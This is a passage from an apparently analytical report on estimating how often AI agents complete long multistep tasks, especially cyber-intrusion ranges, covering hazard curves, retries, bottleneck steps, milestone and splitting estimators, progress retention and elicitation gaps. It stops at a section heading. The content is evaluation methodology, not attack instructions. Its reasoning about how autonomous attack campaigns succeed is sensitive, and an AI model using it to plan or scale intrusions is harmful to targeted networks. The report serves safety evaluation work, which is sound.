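Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. A constant hazard implies 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant-hazard curve also fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Other evidence was less favourable, as METR put its models' 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons. Humans departed further from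 a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which under a constant hazard implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which lets the hazard change during a task. The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before success drops off. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard.

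The difference is large for tasks far beyond a model's reach, the ones that matter before an onset. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.1%. A Weibull curve gives 0.4% if κ is 0.9 and 6% if it is 0.6. METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon one quarter of the 50% horizon, gives 9%. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR curves fit the data about equally well, because they differ mainly at the extremes, where data are scarce.

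A falling hazard curve also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail per minute as they work. Ord had noted that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that mixing them makes the hazard appear to fall. Suppose that an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard across all tasks would give only 20% (45% squared) at two hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but the easier kind accounts for a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

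Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of this kind can't rule out even a rising hazard. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, since a model tends to fail a hard task every time. When Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data, the estimates for all five frontier models in the older release pointed to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's reading. The pattern was weaker in the newer release, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that humans had been timed on.

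Even this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps given as a separate task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each calculation uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. Arithmetic is very different from network intrusion, but the experiment shows that a step may not have a fixed success rate to use in the product rule.

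### Retries, shared causes and inherited errors

The simple rule also assumes that the first failure ends the trial, but an agent that notices a failed step can often try again. If a model passes each step 80% of the time and gets one independent retry per step, its success per step rises to 96%, and its end-to-end success on 32 steps rises from 0.08% to 27%. A second retry raises end-to-end success to 77%.

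These figures assume that the model always notices when a step has failed. If it notices half of its failures and retries once, end-to-end success is only 1.7%. Better error-checking alone could take this model from 0.08% to 27%, even if its success rate on a single attempt at each step stayed the same. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some reason to expect such gains. In transcripts of failed runs, older models tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while newer models adapted to mistakes much better. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 frontier models on long computer tasks, shows that the problem persists. Agents that stopped early had often failed to check properly whether they were finished.

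Retries also require an environment that tolerates failed attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that its ranges do not penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts. A model that can try a step fifty times there might be stopped after its third attempt on a monitored network. Retries also use up the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks where it examined this, none of which were in cybersecurity.

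A shared cause can also raise end-to-end success far above the product of the average step success rates. For example, a model might choose a good plan in half of its trials and then pass each step 98% of the time, but pass each step only 62% of the time in the other half. Its average step success is 80%, as in the first row of the table. Its end-to-end success is 26%, and nearly all of those successes come from trials with a good plan. Multiplying the average step success rates would underestimate end-to-end success by a factor of more than 300.

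Errors that lead to more errors have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without intermediate reasoning, even the best model in that experiment fell below 50% end-to-end success within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by the earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. These later errors make recovery less likely where it is possible, but they make no difference in a strict chain, where the first error ends the trial.

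The same problem occurs in software repair, a more realistic task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

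Peng and colleagues recommend the product of the step success rates as a baseline, not as a description of how agents behave. A whole-chain success rate above the product may reflect recovery, and a rate below it may reflect accumulated damage, though neither proves the cause. When the product is close to zero, a record of failures is little evidence of recovery or damage, so estimating the whole-chain rate from step tests needs separate treatment.

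### One step that blocks the rest

In a strict chain, end-to-end success cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If a model passes 31 steps 98% of the time but always fails the remaining one, it never completes the chain. Its average step success is 94.9%, almost the same as for the model in the third row of the table, which finishes 19% of the time.

A bottleneck like this can make the onset sudden on any scale. As the other 31 steps improve from 80% to 98%, the average step score rises from 77.5% to 94.9%, but success on the whole chain stays at exactly zero. If the next model then passes the missing step 98% of the time, the average rises another three points and success on the whole chain jumps to 52%. A log chart can't smooth out this jump, because success on the whole chain didn't rise gradually beforehand.

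Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat an attack as a sequence of tactics, each with its own probability of success, and note that one new capability can open an entire route to harm. They contrast their approach with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who define a bottleneck as a step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. A step that takes many resources calls for a different warning from a step that no model can complete. Reducing the resources a step requires helps attackers who could already complete it, whereas a step that no model can complete may take almost no time for someone who knows how to do it.

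Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial-control range, may have contained a bottleneck. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview never completed the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. We can't tell from the completion rates alone whether the later version got past one difficult step or improved at many.

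AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar uncertainty on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain long work. If it lacked only the skill, one lesson or hint might get it much further, but otherwise it would probably stall again soon.

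### How partial scores mislead

Evaluators use partial scores because counting only complete successes discards so much information. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, abandoned pass-or-fail scoring for this reason, and its tasks now have 27 checkpoints on average. For The Last Ones, AISI reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for Mythos Preview in its first tests and 16 for Opus 4.6.

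If all 32 steps were equally hard, the simple product rule would roughly translate Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps into 97.6% success per step and 46% end-to-end, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 into 95.3% per step and 22% end-to-end. In ten attempts each, Mythos Preview finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did. Both results are below the predicted rates, which would make sense if some of the harder steps came late in the chain. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since a model with a 22% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. The runs also had a limit of 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress as they approached it, so the averages partly reflect how fast a model works.

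A high step count can overstate the danger when a bottleneck lies near the end. Suppose the impossible step comes last for the model that passes each of the other 31 steps 98% of the time. That model completes 22.8 steps on average but never finishes the chain. A model without the bottleneck averages only slightly more, 23.3 steps, but finishes in 52% of trials.

The same kind of score can understate the danger when the bottleneck comes early. If the first step is the one the model can't do, the model scores zero, however well it would handle the other 31. An attacker who gets past that step by hand, or buys access from someone else, has a model that completes the rest of the chain more than half the time.

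Averages can also hide successes. An average of 16 steps could come from ten runs that all stopped at step 16, or from five complete attacks and five runs that failed immediately. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the result of every run. A fixed list of steps can also mislead, because a model may reach the goal by a shortcut the designers did not foresee and skip many of the listed steps. *OSWorld 2.0* allows for different routes by checking the final state of the computer instead of requiring a set order. For an attack, evaluators also need to record separately whether the model reached the goal, since a shortcut could otherwise look like a half-finished attempt.

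## Can tests of separate steps stand in for the whole task?

A model that never finishes a chain of steps seldom reaches the last ones, so evaluators learn little about those steps from full runs. If one run in a hundred reaches the final milestone, they need about a thousand runs to watch the model try it ten times. They could instead start the model at the final milestone and get ten tries from ten short runs. By doing this at every milestone and multiplying the success rates, they might be able to estimate the success rate on the whole task without seeing the model complete it.

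### Starting the model partway through

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined two ways to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed both earlier that year.

The simpler one is the milestone method. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the model must pass in a fixed order, and for each milestone they prepare a starting state with all the earlier work complete. In a network attack, the third milestone might start with a stolen password and an open connection to a second machine. Evaluators then run the model several times from each state and count how often it passes that one milestone. If it passes milestone i in s_i of n_i runs, they estimate the success rate on the whole task as:

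p ≈ (s₁/n₁) × (s₂/n₂) × … × (s_k/n_k)

This is the product rule with measured rates, each conditional on the model having passed the earlier milestones. The plain product is zero if the model fails every attempt at any one milestone. Phuong and colleagues avoid this by putting a uniform prior on each rate, so a milestone failed in all ten attempts gets an estimated rate of 1/12.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each one 10% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is then one in 10,000, so a hundred complete trials would almost certainly all fail. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, and multiplying the four measured pass rates would estimate the whole-task success rate with a typical relative error of 64%. Evaluators would need about 24,000 complete trials to match even that low precision.

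Højmark and colleagues show that, with N runs at each milestone, the variance of the product of the measured success rates is never larger than the variance of the share of successes in N complete trials. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly. For two milestones with success rates q₁ and q₂, the variance from complete trials minus the variance of the product is q₁q₂(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(N − 1)/N², which can't be negative.

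Scoring milestones within complete runs doesn't provide this gain. The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into 9 milestones, and evaluators score each milestone as a single continuous run reaches it, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Suppose ten runs start, four pass the first milestone, and one of those four passes the second. The conditional rates are 4/10 and 1/4, and their product is 1/10, the share of runs that passed both. To learn more, evaluators need extra runs that start at later milestones, and the result then depends on the states those runs start from.

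### Multilevel splitting

Physicists faced the same problem when estimating how often a particle gets through nuclear shielding that stops nearly all of them. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, trace the solution, multilevel splitting, to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited von Neumann with the idea. The analyst marks a series of levels between the starting point and the rare event. Whenever a simulated path first reaches a level, the program splits it into several copies that continue independently. If 100 of 1,000 paths reach the first level, the first conditional rate is 10%. If each of those paths then becomes ten copies, and 80 of the 1,000 copies reach the second level, the second rate is 8%. The product of all the rates is an unbiased estimate of the rare event's probability, meaning that its average over many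 repetitions equals the true value.

Researchers have reinvented splitting many times, for example to study lost data packets in telecommunications and the shapes of polymer chains. Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method to subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) lists subset simulation as a variant of splitting. In another variant, the analyst keeps the number of paths constant by drawing new starting points at random from the paths that reached the previous level. Højmark and colleagues did nearly the same with AI agents, continuing each run at a later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the milestone before it. Phuong and colleagues instead started their runs from solutions written by people.

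Multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate for two reasons that may not apply to an AI agent. First, the copies start from states that the process itself reached, whereas an agent may be started from a solution written by a person. Second, a particle must cross every level to get through the shield, but an agent may complete the task without reaching some of the milestones.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to a much smaller event inside a language model, estimating how often one particular token would be the model's top choice, at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the strongest alternative in two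 of the three models and nearly tied in the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are also the more dangerous error when evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the milestone method tends to underestimate.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten short tasks, several adapted from GAIA, with two to eight milestones each. The tasks involved computer commands, Python programs, logic and arithmetic, and each milestone depended on the result of the one before. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers ran each full task and each separate milestone 100 times, so they could compare the method's estimates with observed success rates.

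They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer counted. The table shows five of the tasks and the average of all ten.

| Task | Success by the outcome rule | Success by the strict rule | Milestone estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
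| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 46% | 39% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% |
| Write three scripts, each using earlier output | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% |

Under the strict rule, the success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. Under the outcome rule, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low. Some of the seven misses could be due to chance. On the task with three scripts, for example, the success rate was 76% and the upper end of the interval was 75.3%, a difference that means little after 100 runs. But four of the gaps are too large to explain by chance, including those on the freon, folder and food-sales tasks.

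Most of the error came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone as prescribed. On average, these runs accounted for 12 percentage points of the error. Multiplying the milestone rates gave an average of 44%, close to the 46% under strict grading. On the freon task, about a third of the runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone. The milestone method can't count such successes because it estimates only how often the model completes the task by the evaluators' prescribed route. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several faults. They expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex and allow more routes. A network attack would probably be such a task, since an intruder who can't crack a password may find another way in.

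The estimate for the hardest task had a different problem. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and every run at the second milestone started from one of their poor solutions. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Only one complete run in 100 had succeeded under the strict rule, which is too few to show which estimate was closer. This was also the only task with a success rate near the range that matters before an onset. On the other nine, the models gave the right answer at least 25% of the time, which makes the estimates easier to check but also unnecessary, because researchers can measure success directly.

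### When an expert picks the next action

If the model never passes some milestone, Phuong and colleagues use the second method, expert best-of-N. Each time the model has to act, it proposes N actions, and the evaluators sort them by the probability the model gave each one. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that should make progress, and the model continues from there. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model is getting.

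The evaluators convert this help into a probability. If the expert picks the action in position i on the list, the evaluators record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Each bit halves the estimated success rate, so the choice multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to one over an infinite list, so they can serve as a prior for the position of the first useful action.

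Højmark and colleagues ran this method three times on each of their ten tasks, with 16 proposals per step. Every estimate was too low, and the average was 3%, compared with an actual success rate of 58% under the outcome rule. The estimates also ranked the tasks badly. In the easiest task, GPT-3.5 had to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%. The hardest task, with a success rate of 3%, got a higher estimate of 0.8%.

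The conversion factor causes this because it can't exceed 1/2, even at a step where almost any action would work. The doubling task has eight milestones, so eight first choices give an estimate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues compare the method to importance sampling, in which analysts make a rare event happen more often and then correct for the change. The correct weight is the probability of an action when the model works alone, divided by its probability when the expert chooses. For an easy step, this ratio should be close to one.

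A better table for converting bits into probabilities would not solve the problem. Suppose evaluators add a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task. This adds at least one bit of help but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a very hard one, and no table can assign two different success rates to the same number of bits.

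The method could also overestimate success at a hard step. Suppose one proposal in 100 would work and the order of the list is uninformative. The expert will find a useful action among 16 proposals only 15% of the time. If the evaluators ignore the runs in which the expert finds nothing, the average factor for the rest is about 6%, six times the true rate. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages because a success rate of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. They still found no overestimates, but most of their tasks were easy.

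Expert best-of-N can still show whether a model ever proposes the action a hard step requires, including on tasks that don't divide into milestones. But it takes a lot of expert time, because an expert has to read the proposals at every step, and the result is not a usable estimate of the success rate.

### What a failed attempt erases

Both methods estimate the success rate of a single trial, but an attacker may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from such a campaign depends heavily on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure.

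In this model, a task consists of k milestones in a fixed order, and the attacker has a budget of B attempts, each of which is one try at the next milestone. A trial from the start that fails at the third milestone therefore uses three attempts. After a success, the attacker moves on to the next milestone. After a failure, it returns to the last checkpoint. Under full reset, the only checkpoint is the start of the task. Under full progress retention, every milestone is a checkpoint, so a failure uses up an attempt but loses no progress. An intruder is close to full reset if each failed move leads the defenders to change every password and close the original way in. An intruder who can keep a stolen password and try again the next day is closer to full retention.

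Let q be the success rate at each milestone, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues write as p. When success is rare, the campaign's chance of completing the task is approximately:

- Bq^k under full reset
- (Bq)^k/k! under full retention

Under full reset, the model needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can start at about B points in the campaign, and each streak has probability q^k. Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, which explains the second formula.

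With four milestones, a success rate of 1% on each, and a budget of 100 attempts, the risk under full reset is about 97 × 0.01⁴, or one in a million, because a streak of four can start at 97 points. Under full retention, the risk is 1.8%, the probability of at least four successes in 100 attempts. The approximation gives 4.2% because it is accurate only when Bq is much smaller than one, and here Bq equals one. The next table adds a larger budget and a rule with a single checkpoint halfway through.

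| What the model loses after a failure | Risk in 100 attempts | Risk in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Progress since the start or the halfway point | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 99% |

With ten times as many attempts, the risk grows tenfold under full reset and about a hundredfold with one checkpoint. Under full retention, success goes from unlikely to almost certain. The model's ability is the same in every row, so the same results from the step tests could be consistent with a negligible risk or a severe one.

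### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their model to results from Phuong and colleagues, who had tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task called "Implement paper". The task had four milestones, and both models failed all ten unguided runs at each one. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues concluded that the success rate of one complete trial was below one in 2,700. They gave no guarantee for a campaign of multiple trials.

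The new analysis estimates the largest campaign whose risk stays within 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If all four milestones have the same success rate q, the probability that 40 attempts all fail is (1 − q)^40, which equals 2.5% when q is 8.8%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is about one in 16,600, so the risk stays within 1% for up to 166 complete trials.

For a campaign measured in single attempts, the limit under full reset is 185. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved a limit of 169 with a formula, then extended it to 185 with a computer search over unequal success rates. Under full retention, the same record covers only 10 attempts. A model that kept its progress and had an 8.8% chance of success on each attempt would almost certainly complete the task within 185 attempts.

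They also varied the number of milestones and the number of failures at each. The table gives the largest campaign that stays within the 1% limit, calculated with the formula for full reset.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts under full reset | Attempts under full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
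| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly doubles the size of the campaign that the record covers under full retention, but can multiply that size by 14 or more under full reset. Evaluators who don't know how much progress a real attacker would keep should use the limit for full retention.

The very large limits under full reset come mainly from multiplication and deserve suspicion. If 40 complete trials had all failed, evaluators could only have ruled out success rates above 8.8%, at the same level of confidence. Dividing the 40 failures among four milestones lowers that limit to 0.006%. With eight milestones, the 1% limit would cover about 2.8 million complete trials instead of 166. These results are reasonable only if each milestone is a separate obstacle. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software components. That work implies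 that testing milestones separately gives no advantage over testing the whole task if a common cause may link their results in any way.

### How to divide the trials

The milestone method does not specify how many trials each milestone should get. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that evaluators should divide the trials equally among all the milestones, under both full reset and full retention, if they want to establish a low risk with as few failures as possible.

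When a task has checkpoints, some milestones matter more than others. Suppose each milestone has a success rate of 1%, the first three form one segment, and the fourth is a segment of its own. The model needs about a million attempts to pass the first three in a row, but only about 100 to pass the fourth. An attacker with 10,000 attempts who reaches the fourth milestone with attempts to spare will almost certainly pass it, so proving that it is hard does little to lower the estimated risk. Evaluators should therefore divide nearly all their trials equally among the first three. If the attacker has only 200 attempts, the fourth milestone is also an obstacle and should get about half as many trials as each of the others.

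Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved that these shares are best in the limit where success becomes very rare, but the best division for a small test may be somewhat uneven. The total number of trials depends much more on the reset rule. To show that a campaign of a million attempts at four milestones has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of success, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

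The guarantee holds only if evaluators choose the milestones and the number of trials before they see any results, and only if no trial succeeds. If one of the 40 Gemini runs had passed its milestone, this procedure would have given no limit, and the evaluators would have needed a different statistical rule. Requiring zero successes is a serious restriction near an onset, when a model may already pass the early milestones regularly.

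### Do prepared states resemble the real ones?

All of these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, the model must be no more likely to pass the next milestone than it is when it starts from the prepared state. The model must also have no way to skip a milestone or take another route. Step tests can't check either condition, because they never show the model working through the whole task.

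The real chance could be higher because the model learns during the campaign. After hours of exploring a network, it may know things about it that are missing from the prepared notes. The assumption would also fail if a hidden factor decided whether all of a campaign's attempts succeed. If that factor made every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns and fail in the rest, each of four milestones would have a 1% success rate. Multiplying those rates would give one in 100 million, but the real chance of completing the task would be 1%.

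Prepared states can also make a model look too capable. Sinha and colleagues used a running-total task in which planted mistakes led to more mistakes. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, the largest models were nearly perfect at the hundredth turn. A prepared state with a flawless history would therefore have overestimated how well these models do late in a real run, though the problem may be smaller for models that reason before answering. This overestimate is harmless if evaluators only want an upper limit on the risk, but it makes the product of the steps' success rates a poor estimate of the actual success rate.

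Steps that work separately may also fail when combined. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents exploit 239 software vulnerabilities one at a time, then tried to link them into three-stage attacks. They rejected 92% of the 23,789 proposed links before running anything, often because one break-in did not provide what the next one needed. For instance, an attacker who can only read files on a machine can't launch an exploit that has to run commands there.

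This left 1,840 networks on which the attack looked possible. Even with a working procedure for every step, an agent completed the whole attack on only 1,148 of them, or 62%. In some cases the first break-in left the attacker on a machine without the necessary tools, or the network blocked a connection that the next exploit needed. Other failures may have been the agent's own, since it had only an hour and 300 turns. Evaluators who tested each vulnerability from a prepared state would have missed the obstacles that appeared only when the steps were combined.

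Jiang and colleagues then let several frontier agents attack the 1,148 working networks. Among the runs that got into the first machine, between 24.5% and 47% failed to complete the attack. Success at the first step is therefore a poor predictor of completing the attack, but these figures are consistent with the product rule. A model that passes each of the two remaining stages 87% of the time would fail to finish about 24% of such runs, and one that passes each 73% of the time would fail to finish about 47%.

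Step tests work well when every step starts from a known state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) studies such a case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The researchers gave every agent the strategy and the current position, so they knew the correct input and answer for each step in advance and could estimate the success rate per step from a random sample. The error rate also stayed stable as they added disks and the puzzle became longer. In a network attack, what the model finds at one step changes what it can do at the next, so evaluators can't know each step's input and answer in advance or rely on a stable error rate.

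Evaluators can test the transport assumption at the milestones that a model reaches without help. They can save the complete state of those runs, including the transcript and every machine on the network, and compare the model's success rate from that state with its rate from the prepared state. If the two rates differ, evaluators should not rely on the product. But before the onset, the model may never reach the late milestones without help, in which case evaluators have no real states to use for the comparison.

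## How much of a low score is due to weak elicitation?

Complete trials and step tests both measure a model in one setup, and changing the setup can turn a zero into a high score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes an extreme case. SecEval, a set of multiple-choice questions, limits each answer to five tokens. The server that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it returned an error message for all 2,189 requests. The scoring program searched those messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 tokens increased accuracy to 81.4%.

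Anyone who read the raw output would have noticed that fault. The elicitation gap is usually harder to see. It is the difference between what a model did in a test and what a determined user could get it to do.

### The components of elicitation

Evaluators can change at least seven parts of a setup, and each can make the difference between failure and success.

| Component | How it can turn a zero into a success |
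|---|---|
| Token budget | The model has room to finish a task that would otherwise end partway |
| Tools and scaffolding | The model can run code, search for information or follow a plan |
| Context management | The model keeps essential facts, such as a stolen password, during a very long session |
| Repeated submissions | A wrong first answer no longer ends the trial |
| Feedback | The model learns that an answer is wrong and keeps looking |
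| Parallel attempts | A fresh start avoids an early mistake that would have ruined the trial |
| Further training | The model stops refusing, or learns to apply knowledge it already has |

These components depend on each other. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a budget of 100 million tokens helps little unless the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the session. Feedback on an answer helps only if the model is allowed to submit another.

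The evidence on scaffolding is mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same questions with three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second added a separate planning stage, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

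The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. ReAct also used a different web-browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no benefit from replacing METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. People mostly use these tools interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone, so a scaffold that helps with one kind of work may add nothing in the other.

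### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest study of token budgets, covering up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They also used existing AISI results for five models on The Last Ones and for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to recover a hidden string.

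The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens on the first five benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag challenges and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. Many published tests allow a tenth or even a thousandth as much. On the first five benchmarks, the scaffold summarised long sessions and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without.

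The table gives the average gains in points. The third column counts only the gain beyond the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budgets, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
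| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budget was already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, every model's performance had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

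Feedback on whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it. Feedback also significantly improved eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. Attackers often get this kind of feedback from the target itself, for example when they try a stolen password and see whether it opens the account.

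Token budgets strongly affect cybersecurity scores. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens, and three of the five on The Last Ones were still improving when the test ended. So were all six models on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

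AISI reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each failed 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, and those failures are therefore almost no evidence of what the models could do with more. The only useful evidence of that is the five runs each model had with up to 100 million tokens.

### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

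Giving a model more tokens used to make less difference. AISI reports that many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. But models released since November 2025 have made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical of cyber evaluations.

To examine what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving.

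A token budget that is large enough for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next. AISI estimated 80% time horizons, measured in human working time, for its capture-the-flag challenges. For current frontier models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in 2026.

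The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. These trends are averages, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

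### One long trial or many short ones

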